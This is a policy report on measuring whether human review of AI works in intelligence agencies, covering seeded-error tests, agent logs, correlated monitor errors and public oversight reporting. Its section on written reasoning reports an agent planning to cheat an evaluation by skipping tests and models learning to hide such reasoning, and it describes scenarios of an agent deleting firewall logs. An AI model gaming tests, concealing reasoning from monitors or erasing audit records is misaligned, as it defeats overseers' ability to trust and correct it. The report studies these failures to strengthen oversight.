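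Scoring individuals takes more data than scoring a team. Psychologists call a test reliable if it ranks people consistently, on a scale from zero to one. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 fake images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula shows how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

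new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If a test with 100 items has a reliability of 0.7, one with 200 would have a reliability of about 0.82, and one with 20 about 0.32. An analyst who checks 60 translations a day, with errors planted in 3% of them, would take about 11 weeks to see 100 planted errors. Most agencies could therefore measure how well a team catches errors within months, but should hesitate to rank its members.

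### Why false overrides count too

An analyst could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. So the agency has to read the detection rate (H, for hits) together with the false override rate (F, for false alarms). Signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies to human oversight, combines them in a measure of sensitivity called d′, or "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If analysts catch 75% of errors and wrongly reject 20 of 400 clean translations (5%), then z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 2.3, compared with zero for a reviewer who guesses.

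The table applies this to three invented reviewers who each check 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False override rate | d′ | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 225 | 485 |
| B | 90% | 15% | 2.3 | 270 | 1,455 |
| C | 75% | 40% | 0.9 | 225 | 3,880 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling correct translations from incorrect ones, but B rejects more readily, catching 45 more errors and rejecting 970 more correct translations. An agency might prefer B for sentences that go into warrant applications and A for routine reading. Reviewer C has the same detection rate as A but is far worse at the task, so the detection rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer.

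The formula assumes that the reviewer's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong outputs, and it gives no finite value if she catches every error or never makes a false override. The agency should therefore report H and F as well as d′.

### Recent tests on people

Researchers have begun to test human reviewers of generative AI this way. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors thought the drafts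 were safe.

The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A larger share of doctors (65–75%) left errors in, so many must have edited a draft and still missed its error. An agency that counted every edit as evidence of review would have given those doctors credit for reviewing the draft. The study was small, but its high share of faulty drafts, more than a fifth, favored the doctors.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings (a d′ of about 1.1). They caught 29% of errors when the AI's rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Readers may therefore learn very little from a single detection rate unless the agency also publishes how severe the planted errors were.

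Asking reviewers how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing them. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI's work with a new interface found errors faster and reported more confidence, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Redoing real cases

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes the testers anticipated. A blind second review can find others, because the second reviewer starts from the source. In the invented case, a linguist would translate the recording without being given anything else. A third person would then compare the two translations without knowing which was the machine's. If one said "device" and the other "washing machine", the third person would decide which was right.

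Most second checks aren't blind. The EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to "separately" verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border work (quoted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Both people could see the match the system proposed, so it could lead them to make the same mistake.

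A random sample of accepted outputs is enough to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose analysts checked 10,000 translations and correctly rejected 200, and a linguist blindly redoes 1,000 of the 9,800 they accepted. If she finds ten errors, the analysts probably missed about 98 in all and caught about 67% (200 / 298). Allowing for chance, the detection rate could be from about 53% to 79%. At four minutes per translation, the second review would take her 67 hours. A sample of 400 would take less time, but she would expect to find only four errors, which could easily be too few to distinguish good analysts from bad ones.

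The agency could also record how the analyst checked each sampled output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of AI-generated work, recording how severe each defect was, how long it took to discover and what kind of human review the work had received. An intelligence agency could then compare translations whose recordings the analyst played with ones she approved without listening. The comparison could be misleading, though, because she probably plays the recordings that already seem doubtful.

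When no third person can settle who is right, the agency can at least measure how often two reviewers agree. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two reviewers each approve half of 1,000 outputs and agree on 920, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84, which is high. If each instead approves 950, with both approving 910 and both rejecting ten, they still agree on 920, but chance agreement rises to 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²) and kappa falls to 0.16.

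Kappa is known to drop this way when one answer dominates, as it will when reviewers check good software and approve nearly everything. A kappa of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean that the reviewers are hopeless, but it still matters, because the second reviewer rejected only ten of the 50 outputs that the first rejected. The agency should publish all four counts so that readers can see both how heavily approvals dominate and how often the reviewers disagree about rejections. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since two people with the same weak grasp of a dialect can agree on the same mistranslation.

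### Whether the person improves the result

An analyst who reviews AI translations can catch many errors and still make the final product worse if she also changes translations that were right. To find out whether this is happening, an agency needs to compare how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together do on the same kind of case.

Suppose the agency divides 1,200 recordings at random into three equal groups. Linguists working alone get 84% right, the software gets 88%, and linguists who check the software's output get 91%. Linguists and software seem to do better together than either does alone, but the three-point gain over the software has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, so the agency can't rule out that the linguists add nothing. About 800 recordings in each group would cut the margin to three points. Using the same recordings for all three conditions, with different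 linguists, would also reduce it, because some recordings are much harder than others.

If the linguists don't improve accuracy, the agency may still want a person there to take responsibility or to stop an unlawful use, but it should stop describing that person as a safeguard against mistranslation.

To see how the AI changes people's minds, testers need a reviewer's answer from before she saw the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the two sides with a pair of ratios, which cover only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right:

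- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she adopted the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was right and the AI was wrong.

If an analyst starts out wrong on 90 sentences that the software got right, and switches to the software's answer on 81, her relative AI reliance is 90%. If she starts out right on 60 sentences that the software got wrong, and keeps her answer on 45, her relative self-reliance is 75%. The software helps her correct most of her errors, but she also gives up a quarter of her correct answers when it is wrong.

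Intelligence analysts often give probabilities. For these, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions the "weight of advice", which measures how far someone moves towards the AI's answer as a share of the gap between their answers. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 40%, the AI's estimate is 80% and she settles on 70%, she has moved 30 of the 40 points, so the weight is 0.75. A high weight for every analyst and every question is a useful warning sign, but the measure doesn't show whether an analyst was right to change her estimate.

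### Messages the software left out

Every measure so far concerns outputs that somebody saw. In the invented case, the analyst never opened 11,940 messages, 30 of which were important. Someone has to read some of those unopened messages to find the important ones.

Doing this with a simple random sample takes a lot of reading. If a linguist reads 400 of the 11,940 messages, she will find one important message on average, with a 36% chance of finding none. Finding none would still be compatible with nearly 90 important messages in the pile. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30, she would have to read over 1,100, which would take about two working weeks at four minutes each.

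She can do better by reading more of the messages that narrowly missed the cut-off. If she reads 200 of the next 1,000 and finds five that matter, she has read one in five, so the software probably left about 25 important messages in that group. She should also read some from the bottom of the ranking, in case the software ranks some kinds of important message far too low. But finding nothing important in 200 of the remaining 10,940 would still allow for about 160 important ones. It takes less work to look up where the software ranked messages whose importance became clear some other way, perhaps through an informant.

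*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, gives some idea of how much this kind of checking helps. When officials reviewed only the cases an AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target error rate, even when the AI flagged every error it was capable of detecting. When officials also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 27 jurisdictions met it. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but the AI could not detect some types of error however well it worked, and that problem applies to intelligence too.

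Sampling unread messages intrudes on people's privacy in a way that the other tests mostly avoid. A linguist who reads 400 of them will learn about the lives of perhaps 399 people whose messages the software had not selected for reading. The agency would need legal authority to read messages for testing, and a rule that she can't keep or pass on what she reads unless it is serious.

### Objections to testing

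The most obvious objection is cost, which Langer and colleagues raise. They say checklists are cheap but may not show that oversight works, while experiments need specialists and may have to be repeated whenever the software or the staff change. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that doesn't show whether oversight works, such as confirming that the analyst has a "reject" button. It would be better to choose which tools to test by how much harm their errors could do.

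The workload for testing one such tool seems manageable. Analysts would need 40 hours to review 200 planted errors and 400 clean cases at four minutes each. Preparing the errors would add about 67 hours if each took 20 minutes. The total is under 1% of the 16,000 hours a team of ten analysts works in a year, excluding the work of building safeguards to keep planted errors out of live systems. IPCO's technical experts have too little time to run many tests themselves, but they could review an agency's test design and keep the record of which cases contain planted errors.

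In the airport evidence, scores on imperfect fakes still predicted who would catch real objects, which mostly answers the objection that planted errors are artificial. The evidence also suggests that an agency should treat its detection rate as optimistic and use it more to compare teams, tools or years than to estimate how many real errors analysts catch.

Staff may resent the tests, with some reason. Analysts assume that the material in their queue is real, and an employer that plants false material there is asking for a lot of trust. If their scores affect promotion, they have an incentive to warn each other about test cases or to reject anything doubtful. Individual scores may also be too unreliable to use this way. In the last half-year of Buser and colleagues' airport study, 82% of screeners had seen too few fake images for a score reliable enough to have consequences for them. An agency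 could avoid many of these problems by reporting only team results, telling analysts immediately when they have missed a planted error, and using individual results for coaching.

The hardest objection is that intelligence work often has no agreed right answer. Two experienced analysts can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a man is dangerous, and the agency may never learn who was right. A seeded-error test can't show which analyst was right, and a blind second review can show only how much the judgment depends on the person making it.

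But a reviewer can check many of the steps an AI system takes toward that judgement. If an AI summary cites a report as evidence that the man bought chemicals in March, the reviewer can look up whether the report mentions the purchase. A tester can plant a false citation of that kind and see whether the analyst opens the report.

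## Review when AI agents act in many steps or check other AI

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, deciding for itself which tools to use and what to do next. In one run, it can search an agency's files, select some of what it finds, translate and summarise the selection, and draft a report. Opening a cited source is a good way to check one sentence of that draft, but the agent may have made dozens of choices before writing the sentence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people who give agents a task also give them considerable authority over how to do it.

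Martin's *AI and expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes all intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations. On this view, an AI agent adds another step of delegation to a process that already had many.

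The comparison has limits. If a minister asks an analyst why she ignored a message, the analyst can remember, explain herself and face consequences. An agent asked the same question generates new text that may not describe what happened during the run. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines good delegation as including the transfer of responsibility and accountability. An agent can take over the work and much of the discretion, but the analyst will still have to answer for the report.

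Intelligence agencies have mostly talked publicly about simpler tools. According to ExecutiveBiz, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that AI "coworkers" would help staff with basic tasks such as drafting and editing. A few of the Australian agencies in Jessup's inquiry wanted more autonomous systems, and he thought his advice on governance and auditability would be especially relevant if they adopted them.

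The five countries' own cyber security experts are wary of AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The signals intelligence agencies of all five countries contributed to it, directly or through their cyber security arms. Its security advice is for government and industry and doesn't bind the agencies in their own intelligence work, most of which is probably sensitive.

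### One approval after 40 steps

Suppose the analyst who received the voice message about a "device" now asks an AI agent to find what the agency holds on the unknown phone number and to draft a report.

| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Plans and runs searches, which return 60 messages |
| 7–14 | Keeps 25 messages and sets 35 aside |
| 15–32 | Translates and summarises the 25 |
| 33–35 | Matches the number to a named person |
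| 36–40 | Drafts a two-page report with quotations and references |

At step 11 the agent sets aside a short message in which the speaker mentions buying the phone second-hand. At step 34 it matches the number to the previous owner, whom the agency already suspects of something else. The report is therefore about the wrong man, although every quotation in it is accurate. The analyst opens three of the cited messages, finds that they match the quotations and approves the report.

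She reviewed the finished document roughly as a conscientious reviewer should. The agency could claim 100% review coverage by counting reports, but only 2.5% by counting steps.

Small error rates also add up over a long run. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 steps in a run are right is only about 67% (0.99^40). At 99.9% per step, it is about 96%. In real runs, an agent may notice an early mistake and fix it, or build on it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that mistakes can build in systems with several agents, when one agent invents an output and the agents that receive it accept it as true.

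Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can slowly erode deeper understanding, and that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. An analyst who reads only well-organised reports on 25 selected messages may gradually lose her sense of what the other 35 usually contain.

### Where to put the human check

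The agency could have a person approve the final report, approve certain steps along the way, or examine a sample of complete runs afterwards. To compare these options, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 runs contain one serious error each: 30 in the searches, 25 in the selection, 15 in the translations and summaries, 20 in the identity match and 10 in the drafting. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in any step she checks and none in the others. This slightly underestimates what someone who reads only the final report would catch, because she would sometimes notice that something was odd.

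| Method | Time | Hours per 1,000 runs | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the final report | 10 minutes a run | 167 | 6 |
| Approve the searches, selection, identity match and final report | 45 minutes a run | 750 | 51 |
| Examine all 40 steps in 50 random runs afterwards | 4 hours a run | 200 | 3 |

Approving chosen steps catches the most errors, and catches them before the report goes anywhere. It also takes less time per error than approving only the final report, about 15 hours instead of 28. If checking each search plan takes five minutes, checking only the plans would take 83 hours and catch 18 errors, while reading only the final reports takes twice as long and catches 6.

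The agency needs to examine whole runs afterwards to choose the right steps to approve, even though in the table this method finds three errors and prevents none of them from reaching a report. The other two methods depend on knowing where errors occur, which is only an assumption in this example. Three errors are too few to show a pattern, so the agency would have to keep sampling for months before it moved its checks.

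Adding more approvals can make review less careful. Four approvals per run means 4,000 for every 1,000 reports, and an analyst who has approved 300 sensible search plans may stop reading them. She also needs enough information at each stop to check the agent's work. If the agent reports only that it set aside 35 irrelevant messages, she can't judge whether they were irrelevant without seeing the messages, or at least a line from each.

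Some checks also have to come early to protect people's privacy. If an agent looks up everyone who called the unknown number, it has already intruded on those people by the time anyone reads the report. July guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests controls including live monitoring and a way to halt an agent partway. But an analyst can halt the agent only if she is watching, so it would be safer to make the agent stop and ask before it searches for anyone new.

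MI5 staff write justifications when they examine bulk personal datasets, and MI5 audits those justifications. Agents also complicate these audits, because an agent could generate a fluent justification for each of its searches. The auditors would then be assessing text written by the software, unless the analyst had given her reasons first.

### What a log must hold

A commissioner who arrives six months later can't watch the run, so the agency needs to record it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need after an agent causes harm: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. In the second-hand phone case, a useful log would contain the following.

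| Record | What a commissioner could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether this was the model the agency had tested |
| Instructions, including standing ones from the agency or supplier | Whether anyone had told the agent to favour links to existing suspects |
| Data touched, including messages the agent set aside | That the message about buying the phone was among the 35 |
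| Tools used, with the account and permissions for each use, and any error messages | Whether the agent was entitled to search each database, and whether the search worked |
| Output of every step | That the wrong name first appeared at step 34 |
| The human's action, with times | That the analyst opened three messages, all of them cited |

Error messages are easy to overlook. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that normally looks up a person's orders but offers generic advice when the order system rejects its request. In an intelligence report, a failed search could look exactly like one that found nothing.

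It matters which account an agent uses for each tool, because the agent may have wider access than the person instructing it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that investigators need this information to tell whether an incident came from badly managed identities or from someone getting around the access controls. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a procurement agent's privileges and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. In another, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. An agency should therefore keep the record of a run somewhere the agent can't write to.

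It should also save the outputs, because a commissioner may not be able to recreate them. A language model can give different answers to the same instructions, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model before the review.

Complete logs reduce privacy because they duplicate intercepted messages, including those of people who turned out to be irrelevant. An agency that must destroy a message must also find the copy in the log. Instead of the text, the agency could log a reference number for each message and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Once the agency had destroyed the message, the commissioner could still see that the AI agent had set it aside, but not what it contained.

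A thousand runs would produce 40,000 steps, far more than inspectors could read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes "scanners", automated methods for finding patterns in logs, which can work during a run or afterwards. A simple scanner could list every run in which the agent named a person based on a single record. Inspectors would still need to read some randomly chosen runs, or they would see only the problems that someone had thought to scan for.

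Logs could also improve on current practice. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* observes that an analyst's most important steps, such as the alternative explanations she considered, are missing from the finished document. It argues that AI tools could record those steps and turn the product into a searchable, auditable log. This is plausible for searches and selections, which leave a trace in the system, but more doubtful for reasoning.

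### A model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not accurately explain what they did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December paper for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

So a commissioner should treat written reasoning as a lead and check it against what the agent did. The reasoning can be valuable evidence of a fault. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that openly wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. They also cite evidence that training a model not to write such things can lead it to hide the behaviour. Reasoning that shows no sign of trouble is therefore only weak evidence that the agent behaved properly. If the agent wrote at step 11 that it had weighed all 60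 messages carefully, the inspector still has to check the log to see whether it opened them.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises an earlier report by the institute, which found that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems. But the report listed text-based reasoning among the properties that may not last, since future models might reason in internal states that people can't read. An agency that bought a tool expecting inspectors to be able to read its reasoning might lose that safeguard in an upgrade. Records of searches, files and approvals would still be available, because the agency's own systems can produce them.

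### When a second model adds a check

Jessup found that some Australian agencies were "employing AI itself to monitor and audit AI models". He didn't name the agencies or describe the systems, which could range from an alarm for unusual data to a language model that grades another model's output. This approach is appealing because software can check all 40,000 steps without the lapses in attention that a bored human reviewer might have.

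Whether it adds much depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each mistranslates a share p of sentences, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where zero means unrelated and one means identical. The share that both get wrong is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The agency sends a sentence to a linguist whenever the models disagree. If p is 5%, and the models make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, the results for 10,000 sentences are as follows.

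| | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Related errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the second model shares | 25 | 310 |
| First model's errors that reach the linguist | 475 (95%) | 190 (38%) |
| Total disagreements | 950 | 380 |

The bottom row could easily mislead a manager. When the models' errors are related, the models disagree less than half as often and the linguist has less to do, so the system seems to be working better even though it catches far fewer mistakes.

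Related errors appear to be common across AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models and for pairs with the same developer or underlying design. An agency that bought the two best models on the market might therefore get less independence than it expected.

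Choosing a different type of software may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to judge text against set criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and each supplier's more advanced version had the same problem. The study covered only two specialised models, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

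The agency also can't work out the models' accuracy from how often they agree. Methods for estimating accuracy this way usually assume independent errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that they fail when models share errors. The agency can detect some errors when a model contradicts itself. If the model accepts both that the man bought the phone in March and that he didn't, one answer must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. But this check misses errors that a model makes consistently.

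A second check is more independent when it starts from different evidence. A model that only compares the agent's report with the cited messages would approve the report, as the analyst did. A model given all 60 messages and asked "who uses this phone?", without seeing what the agent selected or concluded, would have a fair chance of finding the second-hand purchase. Ordinary software can also confirm that each quotation appears in its source or look up when the number last changed hands.

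Even the related models in the table sent 190 errors to the linguist that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. That is a good reason to add a second model, provided the agency doesn't then cut human review because it assumes the model catches 95% of errors. The agency could measure the overlap by running both models on the planted errors it uses to test its analysts.

### AI in the overseers' own offices

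Oversight bodies also have too much to read. When IPCO began exploring AI for its own work in late 2024, it looked for friction and inefficiency in its systems and identified a few possible uses. Its Technology Advisory Panel is advising on them. IPCO has promised to keep a human in the loop, but how many problems that person could find would depend on what the tool showed them.

Suppose IPCO used AI to identify the communications data applications that needed more work, and staff looked closely only at those. A tool that identified 90% of the 29,129 applications staff sent back in 2024 would have let about 2,900 through with little scrutiny. Before relying on the tool, IPCO could test it safely by running it on old applications and comparing its results with staff's decisions. IPCO's records of why staff returned applications would show what kinds of problem the tool missed.

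An overseer might also buy the same model as the agency it inspects. If both used it to translate a recording, the overseer could get the same wrong word as the agency's analyst and take the match as confirmation.

Australia's Inspector-General has moved more slowly. IGIS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* (2026), dated 15 May, states that the office does not use AI in its oversight work. Staff have begun limited tests in corporate, policy and legal functions, using one approved tool on a network supplied by a government department. The office's chief AI officer is its Assistant Inspector-General for agency oversight, who also works on inspecting other agencies' AI. If AI enters its core work, IGIS expects a human to validate the results and make the final decisions. It already logs its trials centrally and could use those records to publish how often staff had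 to correct the tool.

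## What a public annual report can show without revealing secrets

An office that tests AI on policy papers can safely publish how often its staff corrected the drafts. An intelligence agency has to be more careful with such figures, because hostile states read oversight reports. But most measures of human review are proportions, which rarely reveal much about an operation.

In Britain, the annual report matters more than it used to because IPCO is now on the Freedom of Information Act's list of security bodies. Material from IPCO or about it is therefore absolutely exempt from requests under the Act. IPCO reports that Leveson still wants to be as open as he can without compromising operations, but outsiders can't use the Act to obtain what he leaves out of the report. Privacy International had to piece together how agencies use AI from leaked documents, "cryptic procurement requests" and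 public statements.

### From a classified finding to a public page

Suppose an IPCO inspector finds that analysts at one agency approved machine translations without playing the recordings. She tells the agency in a classified report. IPCO's staff then decide whether to include the finding in the draft annual report, probably with fewer details. The draft goes through what Leveson calls "fact and sensitivity checks". The agencies presumably take part in these, since they know best which details could do harm.

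Under section 234 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Commissioner sends the report to the Prime Minister "as soon as reasonably practicable" after the end of the year. The Prime Minister must publish it and lay it before Parliament, but may leave out any part whose publication would be against the public interest or would harm national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being, or the work of the authorities that IPCO oversees. That last ground is broad, because an agency could argue that almost any bad publicity makes its work harder. The Prime Minister must consult the Commissioner before leaving anything out, but the Commissioner can't veto the decision. The Prime Minister must also tell Parliament whether anything is missing.

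In April 2016, Keir Starmer, then an opposition spokesman, proposed that the Commissioner report to Parliament instead of the Prime Minister, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Annual and other reports* (2016). Parliament kept the Prime Minister's role, which Starmer was exercising nine years later.

Leveson submitted his report for 2024 on 24 July 2025, and the government published it on 16 December, 145 days later. Starmer told Parliament that, after consulting departments and agencies, he had found nothing in it too sensitive to publish. So the wait protected no secrets, unless officials persuaded IPCO to change the text. Parliamentary recess explains only part of the delay.

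Based on their publication dates, IPCO's nine *Annual Reports* so far came out between 10 and 17 months after the year they covered, with a median of 13. The slowest was the report for 2023, which Starmer (2025) laid before Parliament on 22 May 2025. IPCO then reorganised its report around themes, partly in the hope of publishing sooner. The next report took about 11½ months, and the latest, published in October, took about 10. That is still slow for AI, because agencies might replace their tools before the public can read about them. The public had to wait almost two years for a report on January 2024, for example, and an agency using a translation tool that month might have replaced it by then.

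The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers that also oversees the agencies, works to a tighter timetable. According to its *ISC Annual Report 2022 2023* (2023), each report first goes through a factual check, then the agencies may request redactions on the Prime Minister's behalf. The committee next asks the Prime Minister to confirm the text within ten calendar days, and printing and other preparations usually take about three more weeks. On that timetable, the public would have had Leveson's report by late August. The ten-day deadline is only a convention, though, and the Institute for Government notes that a request for redactions can lead to negotiations.

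IPCO can also publish quickly. It gave the government and the courts its closed report on Agent X, the MI5 informant, on 6 July 2026. Two days later it submitted an "open security-checked version" (IPCO, 2026), which it published on 16 July. The case was unusually urgent, but it suggests that publication is faster when an oversight body writes the public version alongside the classified one. It could do the same with a page of AI statistics.

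The public can learn that a review took place even when every finding has to stay secret. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, a statement to Parliament, Starmer (2026) disclosed that the committee had sent him a closed report on cloud technologies on 5 January and that the government had replied on 6 March, but he revealed nothing about the report's contents. A commissioner with a classified report on AI could at least disclose its subject and the date by which the agencies must respond.

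### Details that could help an adversary

Whether a figure is dangerous mostly depends on whether someone could use it to avoid surveillance or identify a target.

| Detail to withhold | How an adversary could use it | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| The name and version of a translation tool | Buy the same tool and find phrases that it mistranslates | The number of AI uses at each level of risk |
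| The number of messages collected from one group or network | Learn that the agency has access, and roughly how much | A rounded total across agencies |
| The detection rate for one dialect | Switch to the dialect in which analysts miss most errors | One rate for all languages combined |
| The dates on which a fault began and ended | Work out which conversations the agency misunderstood | The number of faults that year |

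A combined detection rate is much safer to publish. An adversary who reads that analysts catch 78% of translation errors across all languages still doesn't know which messages the software will get wrong or whether an analyst will read them.

Figures that are harmless separately can reveal secrets when combined. If a report gives 41 AI-related errors and a rate of 0.2 errors per 1,000 outputs, anyone can calculate that the agencies used about 205,000 outputs. A total for several agencies is probably harmless, but the same calculation for one agency's translations from one language might reveal how much it collects. A commissioner should check all the figures together, including those published in earlier years, before approving any of them.

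IPCO already publishes quite detailed numbers. Its error tables for 2024 give separate figures for each agency and power, including 15 errors by MI5 involving informants and a single communications data error at MI6. It also summarised four cases in which police and other authorities outside the intelligence agencies sought call data that could identify journalists' sources. In one, someone had phoned a regional newspaper to report the location of two explosive devices, and the applicant asked for an hour of the newspaper's incoming calls. IPCO left out names and places, but readers could still understand why a judge had approved the request. IPCO could describe an AI error in the same way.

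IPCO is more guarded about large datasets that include health records. It does not say whether the agencies used their power to keep and examine these datasets, but it does say that it found no non-compliance and made no recommendations. This is better than silence, but a reader can't tell whether inspectors examined 20 such datasets or none. A similar statement about human review of AI would be of little use unless it also indicated roughly how much inspectors had checked.

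IPCO limits its statistics both to protect secrets and to avoid figures that could be "partial or misleading". It may therefore publish less about the intelligence agencies when it can't give the context. This is reasonable up to a point, but an agency could make the same argument about any embarrassing number. It would usually be better to publish the number with a sentence explaining its limits.

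Officials sometimes overestimate the harm that disclosure would do. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, describe a ruling of 19 November 2026 by the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints. The government had argued that it would damage national security to confirm whether Apple had received a secret order concerning its encrypted iCloud service. The judges disagreed and confirmed the order, although they will hear crucial parts of the case in private. It was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. When an agency objects to publishing a figure, a commissioner should ask exactly what an adversary could do with it.

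### The missing devices at GCHQ

IPCO's report for 2025 used a rough figure to disclose a damaging finding. GCHQ could not account for USB sticks, external hard drives, memory cards and other storage devices, and estimated its losses as "in the thousands". Martin reported that some of the devices may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO was "very concerned" and criticised GCHQ for taking so long to investigate.

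Tom's Hardware's *Intelligence agency misplaced 'a very significant number' of removable drives* quotes Leveson as writing that GCHQ still lacked a clear understanding of the "scale, location, and recoverability" of the lost media several years after he first learned of the problem. GCHQ says it has since fixed the problem.

The public learned what kinds of device were missing, roughly how many, what they might contain and how slowly GCHQ had responded. IPCO did not publish a list of the devices or the systems they came from. The disclosure carries some risk, because anyone who has found a USB stick in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, now has more reason to look at it. But IPCO and the government evidently thought the public should know.

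"In the thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000. GCHQ may have rounded the figure for security, but it probably didn't know the exact number. Exact counts have been published before. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee once disclosed that GCHQ had failed to account for 35 laptops, three of which definitely held top secret information, according to ITPro's *GCHQ's 'cavalier attitude' leads to 35 lost laptops*. When a commissioner publishes a rough figure, it would help to say whether the agency knows the exact one.

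IPCO handled GCHQ's misidentification of innocent people in a similar way. It gave the number of stops at ports and airports, but said only that the internet application that caused the mistake belonged to a class that relatively few people use. Even from this description, Martin could suggest some types of technology that might have been responsible.

If IPCO can publish these findings, it could presumably also report that analysts at one agency had approved thousands of machine translations without opening the recordings. That would embarrass the agency, but a foreign spy wouldn't learn which recordings they were.

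### A specimen page

The example below was written for this reference, and all its numbers are invented. It builds on the ICO's guidance on human review, the defect tracking in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, none of which was written for intelligence agencies. It covers three intelligence agencies together. "High-risk" means that an output could contribute to a warrant application, a watch-list entry or an arrest. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

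| Measure | This year | Last year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses at high, medium and low risk | 12, 35 and 90 | 9, 30 and 60 | Agencies' registers |
| Review coverage of high-risk uses | 88% | 79% | Agencies' logs |
| Coverage at the agency with the lowest figure | 35% | 40% | Agencies' logs |
| Detection rate in high-risk uses | 78% (74–82%), from 400 planted errors | 70% (63–76%), from 200 | Commissioner's tests |
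| False override rate in high-risk uses | 3% (2–4%), from 800 correct outputs | 4% (2–6%), from 400 | Commissioner's tests |
| Reported errors in which AI played a part | 41, of which inspectors found 7 | 23, of which inspectors found 4 | Error reports and inspections |
| Recommendations about AI | 18 made, 13 closed, 11 still open | 14 made, 8 closed, 6 still open | Commissioner's records |

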